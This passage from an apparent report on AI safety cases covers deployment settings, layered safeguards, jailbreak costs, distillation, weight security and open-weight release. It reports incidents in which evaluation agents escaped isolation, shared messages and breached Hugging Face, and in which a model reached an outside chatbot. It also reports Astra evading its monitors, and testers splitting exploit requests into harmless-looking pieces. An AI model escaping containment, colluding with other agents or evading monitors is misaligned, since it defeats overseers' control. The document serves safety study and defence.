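The surrounding conditions can bias a result in both directions at once. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network, again with cyber safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target in every completed run. The attack was easier because no security team was responding, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. No single correction converts the result into an estimate of real-world risk, so the developer has to report each condition.

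Results in the same document can describe different systems. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the production safeguards and says these tests measure only one layer of protection. It ran its tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place. A safety case that cites both should give the configuration beside each number: the checkpoint, active safeguards, system prompt, scaffold, reasoning setting, budget and test environment.

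### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. OpenAI says that its approach to cyber misuse layers trained refusals, classifiers, and the later detection and disruption of threats. It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of such layers. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, multiplying gives 1%. But this is right only if their failures are unrelated. The general rule is:

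P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A developer needs to know how often the second layer misses the cases that the first layer has already missed. This rate equals the second layer's overall miss rate only when the two layers' failures are independent.

| Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | Requests that pass both layers |
|---|---|
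| 10% (unrelated failures) | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (identical failures) | 10% |

Failures can be related even when the layers have no direct connection, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests are disguised, and each layer misses 82% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall (0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.10). But the share passing both is 0.10 × 0.82² + 0.90 × 0.02², or about 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% estimate from multiplying the overall miss rates. A third layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.5%.

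Attackers make this worse because they can choose the disguise. If they all learn to use it, two thirds of their requests will pass both layers, although neither layer has changed. They can also try repeatedly. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of passing both layers, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

External testers at Trajectory Labs found a weakness of this kind in Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that they spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, they split the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall aim. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit with help from a weaker second model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get comparable results unaided, so the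 practical harm may be small. Still, a request that looks harmless by itself could pass the model's refusals, the classifier and a monitor, because all three would be judging the same request.

A model that acts against its developer's intentions could also cause related failures. OpenAI treats Astra's trained alignment as the main protection against this and monitoring as an additional layer. Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. If a training failure made the model try to avoid detection, the monitor would become less reliable when the main protection had already failed.

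How the layers connect also affects the overall miss rate. In Anthropic's cyber filter, the second stage receives only the requests that the first stage passes to it, so a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage missed 10% of the harmful requests it received, the whole filter would miss 19% (10% at the first stage, then 10% of the remaining 90%). The second stage improves the false-alarm rate, because both stages have to flag a harmless request before the filter blocks it. Describing the filter as two layers of protection, without saying how they connect, would suggest a miss rate of 1%.

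A developer can measure the combined miss rate by sending the same attacks to every layer and recording which layers catch each one, including attacks that an earlier layer would have blocked. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate for attacks of that kind is below 1%. Without such a test, the developer can claim from the two miss rates only that at most 10% of harmful requests pass both layers, and only if each layer sees all the traffic. Adding a layer that uses different information should help more than adding another classifier of the same kind. For example, a check on an account's activity over several weeks might connect pieces that look harmless in separate conversations, though it would still miss whatever the attacker got from another company's model.

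## What should be said about the setting in which the system is used?

A check on account activity works only where users have accounts, and a network filter works only on traffic that passes through it. The sample case has one line on accounts and one on monitoring, and leaves out most of what a reviewer would want to know about the setting.

### What the description should fix

The description should name each user group and the check used to admit people to it. For example, "vetted security researchers" might be people whose employers confirmed their jobs, or people who ticked a box. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) includes age and country among the usual restrictions. Developers can apply these by blocking internet addresses or through terms of use, though terms of use are hard to enforce.

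How people access the system affects how much the developer knows about them. On its own website, the developer deals with each user directly. If another company builds a product on the API, the developer may see a single account for thousands of users.

The model's permissions cover everything it can read, change, run or contact. Describing the model as "sandboxed" is too vague. A usable description lists its tools, the network addresses it can reach, the passwords and keys it holds, and any services it shares with other systems.

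Volume matters because failures that are rare per step can happen regularly in a large deployment. If a model takes a harmful action once in a million steps, a test of a thousand steps will almost certainly miss it, but a deployment of ten million steps a day will produce about ten such actions each day. Autonomy, meaning how long the model works between human instructions, determines how far a mistake can progress before anyone sees it. The entry on human supervision should therefore state whether a person approves actions beforehand or reads about them later, and how quickly that person can stop the model.

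The country and sector in which a system is used affect both how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Solaiman and colleagues warn that some languages are spoken mostly in places with fewer resources for monitoring, so a miss rate measured in English may underestimate the rate elsewhere. An error in a hospital's software can do more damage than the same error in a hobbyist's software.

The entry for an excluded use should describe how the exclusion is enforced, such as by a contract term, by training the model to decline, or by closing the accounts of companies that sell the excluded service. These methods differ greatly in strength, and a contract alone does not stop someone who ignores it.

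### The comparison with self-driving cars

Engineers of self-driving cars call this kind of boundary an operational design domain. The term comes from SAE International's J3016 standard and means the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as location, weather, time of day and type of road. A robotaxi's domain might be certain streets in one city, below a set speed, when there is no snow. The car can check most of these conditions with its maps and sensors. If it leaves the domain and no human is ready to take over, it has to bring itself to a safe stop.

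A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a self-driving car's list of roads, because people bring it new tasks every day and connect it to tools the developer has never seen. The user's purpose is often the most important condition, but no sensor can measure it, and an attacker may ask the same question about the same code as a defender. Some users also deliberately try to get the model to operate outside its boundary.

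The comparison still helps with part of the description. A developer can set firm limits, which software can check, on network addresses, tools, spending, session length and the number of copies running at once. The description can therefore define precisely what the model is able to access, even where it can only loosely define what people will ask for.

### The range of access

The usual way of classifying releases comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). It distinguishes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable, and fully open, which adds components such as the training data. The table below leaves out staged release because it is more about timing than degree of access. The table adds vetted partners and fine-tuning through an API because both affect what a safety case can claim.

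| Access | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Whatever their internal permissions allow | Monitor, restrict or stop any use |
| Vetted partners | Use a hosted model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Monitor use and withdraw access |
| Hosted chat | Send requests through the developer's own interface | Filter requests and close accounts |
| API | Build their own software around the model | Filter, limit the rate of requests and block users |
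| Fine-tuning API | Also change the model's behaviour by further training | Inspect the training data and withdraw the result |
| Downloadable weights | Run and alter the model in private | Take down its own copy, but not recall anyone else's |

Solaiman treats gating (restricting access to selected people) as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating is least reliable for downloads, because a recipient can pass the weights on. Users of a hosted model can share a login or a screen, but the developer can revoke the account.

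The actual level of access can also change without the developer deciding to change it. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The leak would have made a safety case that described the hosted service out of date.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues add that making a system available does not mean people can use it. They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, which few individuals could afford. But other companies hosted the same model for about $5 per million tokens of input, so people could use it without owning the hardware. Both prices are from early 2025. A safety case that relies on the cost of hardware to limit who can use a model therefore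 has to consider who else might host it.

The range in the table measures how much outsiders can do with a model. It doesn't measure how much the model can affect them, and on that measure the order may even reverse, because a company may give a model used only by staff wider permissions than most customers would.

### Training, testing and internal use

Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which is broad enough to include use by a company's own staff. A safety case should also cover training and testing, because in both a model may run code and use tools on computers connected to other computers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached the highest capability level, "Critical", regardless of plans for release. In August 2026,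 OpenAI acknowledged more generally that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI recommends documenting alignment training, containment and monitoring before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. For containment, according to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own sandboxes and every service the model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. Developers should also log the actions of agents (models working through a task with tools) in storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

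OpenAI's internal review of a safety case is unusually adversarial. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another employee looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run. It was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

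The table shows what the model can reach and which protections matter most at each of the three stages in OpenAI's November 2026 account. The details of internal use come from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same account.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments without live internet | Sandboxes, virtual machines, a network boundary around the whole cluster, and monitoring |
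| Internal deployment | The wider internet, staff messages, code and internal infrastructure | Trained behaviour, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever users connect, including their own computers | Trained behaviour and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before broader use by employees.

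Evidence from research may not hold in internal deployment, where the model gains live internet access and can see the company's own systems. Most of what OpenAI knows about the model's behaviour comes from a setting that had neither. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model as a result.

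### Three settings that differed from their descriptions

In several incidents in 2026, a developer believed a test environment was closed when it wasn't. The largest began with a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation was scored.

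Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its own models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). IT之家 and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describe the third case in the table, a smaller one from OpenAI in September.

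| Incident | Assumed setting | Actual setting | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI evaluation, July | Agents cut off from the internet and from one another | Agents reached the internet and shared over 70,000 messages and files | A breach of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic evaluations, from April | Tests confined to an isolated environment | Faulty configuration let models reach real systems | Three organisations breached; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
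| OpenAI training run, September | No internet access | A configuration error left a limited way out | The model contacted an outside chatbot; OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |

In all three cases, isolation was an assumption that looked like a described fact. A diagram of the July environment would presumably have shown closed boundaries. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had emailed OpenAI executives months earlier to say that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. Under the September guidelines, an objection like that would belong in the dissenting report, where the training team would have to respond to it.

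The cases differ most in how soon the developer noticed. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face had announced the breach four days earlier. In September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

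OpenAI also replayed the July records through its newer monitoring system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI improved the system with that incident in mind and the recorded agents could not react to being watched. The September alert is stronger evidence because nobody had arranged it.

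In September, a model got out of its isolation at OpenAI, even though the company had spent part of the summer strengthening that isolation and tightening its network restrictions. A safety case for a training run should therefore describe who finds out after the isolation fails, how soon, and what the model could reach in the meantime. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. Results from those attempts would be much better evidence than a diagram of the isolation, provided that the attacking models are at least as capable as the one in training.

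### Checking the setting while the system runs

Some parts of a setting can be enforced by software that refuses to run anything outside the description. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central service of this kind, called Control Room, for its research computers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job requests an identity number from Control Room. Any job that involves agents must be linked to an approved safety case.
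2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
3. If a monitor or a person decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as ended and refuses further requests. Output stops within 35 seconds.
4. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests.

This is similar to the safe stop of a self-driving car. OpenAI placed the control in the software that serves the model because research jobs change too often to enforce it reliably. The Insider adds that the fourth rule applied at first only to research on frontier models, and that OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside the system. The link to a safety case shows only that someone approved a safety case for the job. A person or a test still has to confirm that the job's tools and network connections match what the safety case describes.

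Monitoring has to cover whatever software can't enforce, and the description should include how fast it works. The targets OpenAI set in August, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), require an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the work. An hour could pass before anything stops, which is acceptable only if the model can't do serious damage in that time. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so a developer under pressure has a reason to reduce it.

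With outside users, the developer can check its description of the setting against its logs. If the safety case assumes sessions of under an hour, mostly in English, from customers in ten countries, the logs should roughly match. A growing gap is a sign that the safety case describes a setting that no longer exists. Solaiman and colleagues point out that this monitoring raises privacy concerns, especially when customers send confidential material. The developer can also learn little from logs about who is really using an account.

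Outsiders need access to an internal setting to check it. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations may see checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

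Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was too narrow. Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects the arrangement to deepen. Such access is especially important for checking a setting, because the people who run an environment often know where it departs from its documentation. The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI reached its executives by email, so an assessor with access only to the code and the models would not have seen them.

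## What does a safety case for API access rest on?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still refuse a request, close an account, or replace the model after release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. One argues from inability, as the sample case does. The other relies on safeguards, so the developer's control of the servers matters a great deal.

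### The chain of claims

The argument has five links, and each depends on an assumption that a reviewer can ask about.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests pass through the developer's servers | Every route to the model runs the same checks | A list of all routes, and test requests sent through each |
| The system refuses misuse, or staff detect it | Attackers can't cheaply make harmful requests look harmless | Attacks by skilled, well-paid testers on the system as deployed |
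| The developer removes offenders | A banned person can't easily return | The time and money testers need to open a new account |
| The developer repairs faults | It hears of a new jailbreak and fixes it before anyone can do serious harm with it | Past response times, and practice drills |
| The weights stay put | Nobody steals a copy or rebuilds the model's capabilities from its outputs | Attempted break-ins by hired testers, access logs, limits on outgoing data |

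The developer can repair a classifier that fails for a week, but if someone copies the weights, the other four links don't apply to that copy and the developer can't restore them.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, a team at the company follows much the same sequence in practice. It detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies who is responsible where it can, bans the accounts, and uses what it learned to improve the defences. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyber operations that the team disrupted over six months, including some run by suspected state-sponsored groups. These cases are evidence that detection sometimes works, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many operations the team missed. A developer could estimate the rate by hiding its own test campaigns in real traffic and counting how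 many the team catches.

### From red-team time to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this kind of argument. Without safeguards, its hypothetical assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer uses refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. It also retrains the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours against newly found jailbreaks. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold.

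The developer begins by measuring how much work it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get as many of them answered as possible. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. This gives a curve for each person, showing requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards.
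3. Constant bans would interrupt the search, so red-team members keep their accounts. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them.

The next step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which converts time into risk. In their model, the yearly risk is

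R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to persist, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one where the assistant has no safeguards. It then uses the red-team results to work out p(t) with safeguards:

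p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of harmful requests fulfilled, Q is the number a person would make per day without obstacles, and E(r) is the number of days spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled. The person reaches the same chance of success as they would without safeguards, but E(r) days later. The risk due to the assistant is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

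As an invented example, suppose there are two serious attempts a year, and a successful one would kill 1,000 people. Someone who finishes the necessary work has a 10% chance of success, and someone who gives up earlier has none. The work takes 200 days without an assistant, or 30 days with an unsafeguarded one. The red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 90 days.

| Setting | Days needed | Share of attempts that last that long | Expected deaths per year |
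|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 100 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 5% | 10 |

The assistant adds 96 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 6 with them. If evading the safeguards took more than 170 days, the novice would do better to work alone, and the assistant would add no expected deaths. Even with safeguards, the assistant in this example raises the yearly probability of disaster by about 0.6%, which is 60,000 times the limit in the sample case. To meet that limit, a developer would need far stronger safeguards or a much lower estimate of how many people try.

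### What happens when a safeguard fails

The largest danger to this estimate is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any harmful request. Once one is public, E(r) falls close to zero and the risk rises towards its unsafeguarded level, though gradually, because attempts take time. When Clymer and colleagues simulated such a failure happening suddenly, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The developer in their safety case keeps its red team working after release, watches for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month.

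They say that one month is an arbitrary choice. It would be too slow with the invented figures above, because someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could finish in 30 days, and people already partway through would finish sooner. A developer therefore has to derive its deadline from the harm in question. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that a team responding to a jailbreak on social media could consult the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. The team can do this only if the safety case contains the deadline and the reasoning behind it.

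### Where the estimate is weak

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it and concede that some are false, although they believe a developer can make all of them conservative. In the invented example, if 10% rather than 5% of attempts lasted 120 days, the added deaths would rise from 6 to 16. No experiment can measure that percentage. It comes from expert judgement, as do the number of attempts and the claim that the test requests represent real ones.

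The model also keeps the number of attempts the same with and without the assistant. If the assistant made success look achievable, more people might try, and the estimate would be too low. The model also treats attempts as independent, although a single published jailbreak helps everyone at once. The simulation of a sudden failure partly addresses this second problem.

The paper says that the approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests, and that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that take only a few days. It is also hard to justify when there are many routes to harm, since no list of requests will represent them all. For malware, the paper suggests testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to harmless programming. If the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with more harmful tasks.

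The example's claim that the safeguards will stay in place has the weakest support. It rests on the developer's own policies and a judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Someone who stole a copy of the weights would not need to remove them from the developer's servers. The example also has no separate claims about customers who fine-tune the model or rivals who copy it, so a real developer would have to add a claim for each.

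### Jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. To get answers about biological misuse from one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while another system, released six months later, took over seven hours and a new technique.

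Seven hours is a big improvement, but it is far less than the 90 days in the invented example. An attacker also needs to develop a universal jailbreak only once, so E(r) hardly rises with further requests. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, which is somewhat reassuring as long as the experts' method stays private.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared four companies' models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, well within the $30,000 budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But they left out attacks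 that adapt to the model's responses, so this result is consistent with the institute's record of breaking every model it tested.

The specification should therefore give the date and type of each attack test, the time testers took to find the first universal jailbreak, and the time the developer took to repair it. A developer may also want to include competitors' models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google's framework lets a safety case consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. Google reasons that its own release is then less likely to add much risk. But a developer who argues this way has to check the comparison again whenever the other company improves its safeguards.

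### Fine-tuning by customers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. The weights stay on the server, but the customer gets a model that behaves differently from the one the developer tested. Toh and Jain note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that attackers can use this access to remove trained protections, although the provider could detect such an attack and withdraw the resulting model. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its trends report that fine-tuning access may create weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate.

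Checking the customer's training data won't catch every problem. Toh and Jain cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training. The developer therefore has to test each tuned model before serving it, and with thousands of customers those tests must be automatic. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, an argument that relies on them is fragile. Relying on classifiers that run outside the model is safer, because customers can't retrain them.

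The specification should state who may fine-tune the model, what training data the developer rejects, which tests a fine-tuned model has to pass, and whether the usual classifiers still screen its traffic. If the safety case doesn't cover fine-tuned models, the developer should switch fine-tuning off or write a separate safety case for it.

### Copying through outputs

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can do it without permission by sending a hosted model huge numbers of requests and saving the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's safety concern is that a copy is unlikely to keep the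 original's safeguards.

Refusals do little to stop this, because each request can be harmless. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) points out that a model trained on ordinary coding and defensive-security answers may learn skills that also help an attacker. Bans also have limited effect, because a new account replaces each banned one, according to Anthropic as quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026). One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying with unrelated customers' requests.

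In September, OpenAI described a campaign against its own model in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It reported that the operators sought the model's hidden reasoning and obtained it by interacting with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database. The activity began on 1 July and OpenAI had fully stopped it by 28 July, so the response took almost all of the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow. OpenAI linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

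Both companies have since reported large improvements. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the amount of data copiers harvested by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the new system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless use. In OpenAI's internal test, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

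These figures come from the developers, who have a commercial reason to fight copying, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it notices. More importantly, both results are about hidden reasoning, and a copier can also learn from visible answers. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one student model on a teacher's exact reasoning and another on what an ordinary user sees. The first usually did better at the start. After further training, the second did better except when the students could use the most computation OpenAI tested. Hiding the reasoning may slow copying, but this experiment gives little reason to think that hiding it prevents copying.

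Some people who copy a model don't need an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations from legitimate users. A developer can't see those sales in its own traffic.

The specification should describe how much of the model's reasoning users can see, how much output one customer can collect, and whether customers may resell access. It should also state whether the safety case covers harm done with a copy of the model. If the safety case excludes that harm, its conclusion applies only to the hosted model, and a decision-maker should know that before approving a release.

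### Theft of the weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from the research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels according to the attackers a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies.
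5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

Google DeepMind built this scale into its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version recommended level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for biological or cyber misuse, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic wrote its own standard, ASL-3, and first applied it to a model in May 2025. ASL-3 aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but excluded states that specifically target the company. A safety case that cites either standard should repeat such exclusions, since a state agency that stole the weights could use them itself or pass them on.

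One of Anthropic's controls slows the theft of large files by limiting how fast data can leave its network. The larger DeepSeek model would fill about 800 gigabytes, so stealing it at one megabyte per second would take just over nine days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit doesn't help against someone who carries the model out on a disk.

The ratings also become outdated as attackers get better tools. In AISI's 2026 tests, two OpenAI models took over an undefended simulated company network in every completed run. A developer's rating from before such models existed may now overstate its security. The specification should list every place that holds a copy of the weights, who can read them, which attackers the security is meant to stop, and when someone last tried to break in.

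### Hosting by cloud partners

Developers also offer their models through cloud companies, which may hold copies of the weights and deal with customers the developer never sees. Each part of the safety case then needs someone responsible for it at the cloud company as well as at the developer. In September 2026, OpenAI said its next step against copying was to make sure partner-hosted versions had the same protections as its own products, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. This suggests that some versions did not have them yet. OpenAI had also worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts operating through their services.

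Sharing control creates gaps that neither company would have alone. A person banned by the developer could open an account with the partner, unless the two companies compare their lists of banned users. Someone could also split a suspicious project between the two companies so that neither sees enough to worry about. The weights are only as secure as the least secure host, because a thief needs only one copy.

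For each host, the specification should therefore answer these questions:

- Which checkpoint and which safeguards does it run?
- Who can read the logs, and who can suspend a customer?
- How long does a repair take to reach it?
- Which security level protects its copy of the weights?

The red team should also attack the model through every host. A result from the developer's website is weak evidence about a partner's service if the partner runs different filters.

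### What hosted access costs

The controls that support this argument also have drawbacks, because users of a hosted model lose much of what open weights offer. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of frontier models, but they list the benefits of open weights: private use on one's own computers, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits, and less dependence on a few companies.

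Outside researchers can't examine a hosted model's weights or internal activity without the developer's permission. They may also be unable to repeat an experiment, because the developer may have replaced the version they tested. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains its model every day against jailbreaks. A researcher who tests jailbreaks without permission can be mistaken for an attacker and lose their account. The developer can make exceptions for approved researchers, but then it chooses who checks its claims.

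The host sees what people ask but rarely knows why, and checking their identity doesn't reveal their intentions. If the developer blocks every request that an attacker might make, it also blocks students and people defending their own networks. To serve them, it has to allow those requests and accept that some of the people asking are lying about their purpose.

Customers also depend on the provider's decisions. For example, Anthropic bars the use of Claude in China, which excludes ordinary users along with the companies it accuses of copying. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer's last resort is to restrict access, which would interrupt service to a hospital or a power company as well as to a would-be attacker. The more essential customers a developer has, the more reluctant it will be to restrict access. A reviewer should ask who has the authority to order the restriction, what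 essential customers would use in the meantime, and whether the developer has ever tried it.

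## What changes when the weights are released?

Publishing a model's weights frees users from depending on its provider, but it also removes most of the controls that an API safety case relies on. Buhl and colleagues wrote the sample case for a model behind an API. Rechecking each line as if the developer offered the weights for download shows how much of the argument still holds.

### The sample case with downloadable weights

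In the table, "kept" means a claim still holds. "Weakened" means it holds for the original model but may fail for altered copies or in later years. "Lost" means the developer can no longer make the claim.

| Line in the sample case | With downloadable weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters | True of the published file, and anyone can check it | Kept |
| 10^26 FLOP of pre-training on Common Crawl | Still true of the original model | Kept |
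| Fine-tuned to be helpful, harmless and honest | True until someone trains the model further | Weakened |
| Available through an API to anyone with a free account | Available to anyone, with no account and no server in between | Lost |
| An AI assistant monitors activity and alerts staff | The developer can monitor only copies it hosts itself | Lost |
| Margin for a year of better scaffolds and prompts, and for some further training | Nobody can stop users from going beyond the margin | Weakened |
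| A new safety case once gains use up the margin | The developer can write one but can't apply its conclusion to copies already downloaded | Lost |
| Risk limit of 10^-7 per year for an event with 1,000 deaths | The same limit, which now has to cover altered copies | Kept |
| The system is not capable enough to cause serious harm | Has to be true of the most dangerous altered copy | Weakened |
| Capability tests and outside attackers | Show too little unless the testers could alter the weights | Weakened |
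| Expert advice on where dangerous thresholds lie | The thresholds may need to be lower | Weakened |
| Forecast of gains after release | Has to cover as many years as people keep using the weights | Weakened |

The sample case loses only three of its twelve lines because it rests on an inability argument, which depends little on accounts or monitoring. But the developer must now also show inability for altered copies. Tse and colleagues point out that testing a model only by sending requests and reading the answers gives a lower bound on its worst behaviour. The developer therefore also needs testers who retrain the model to make it as dangerous as they can.

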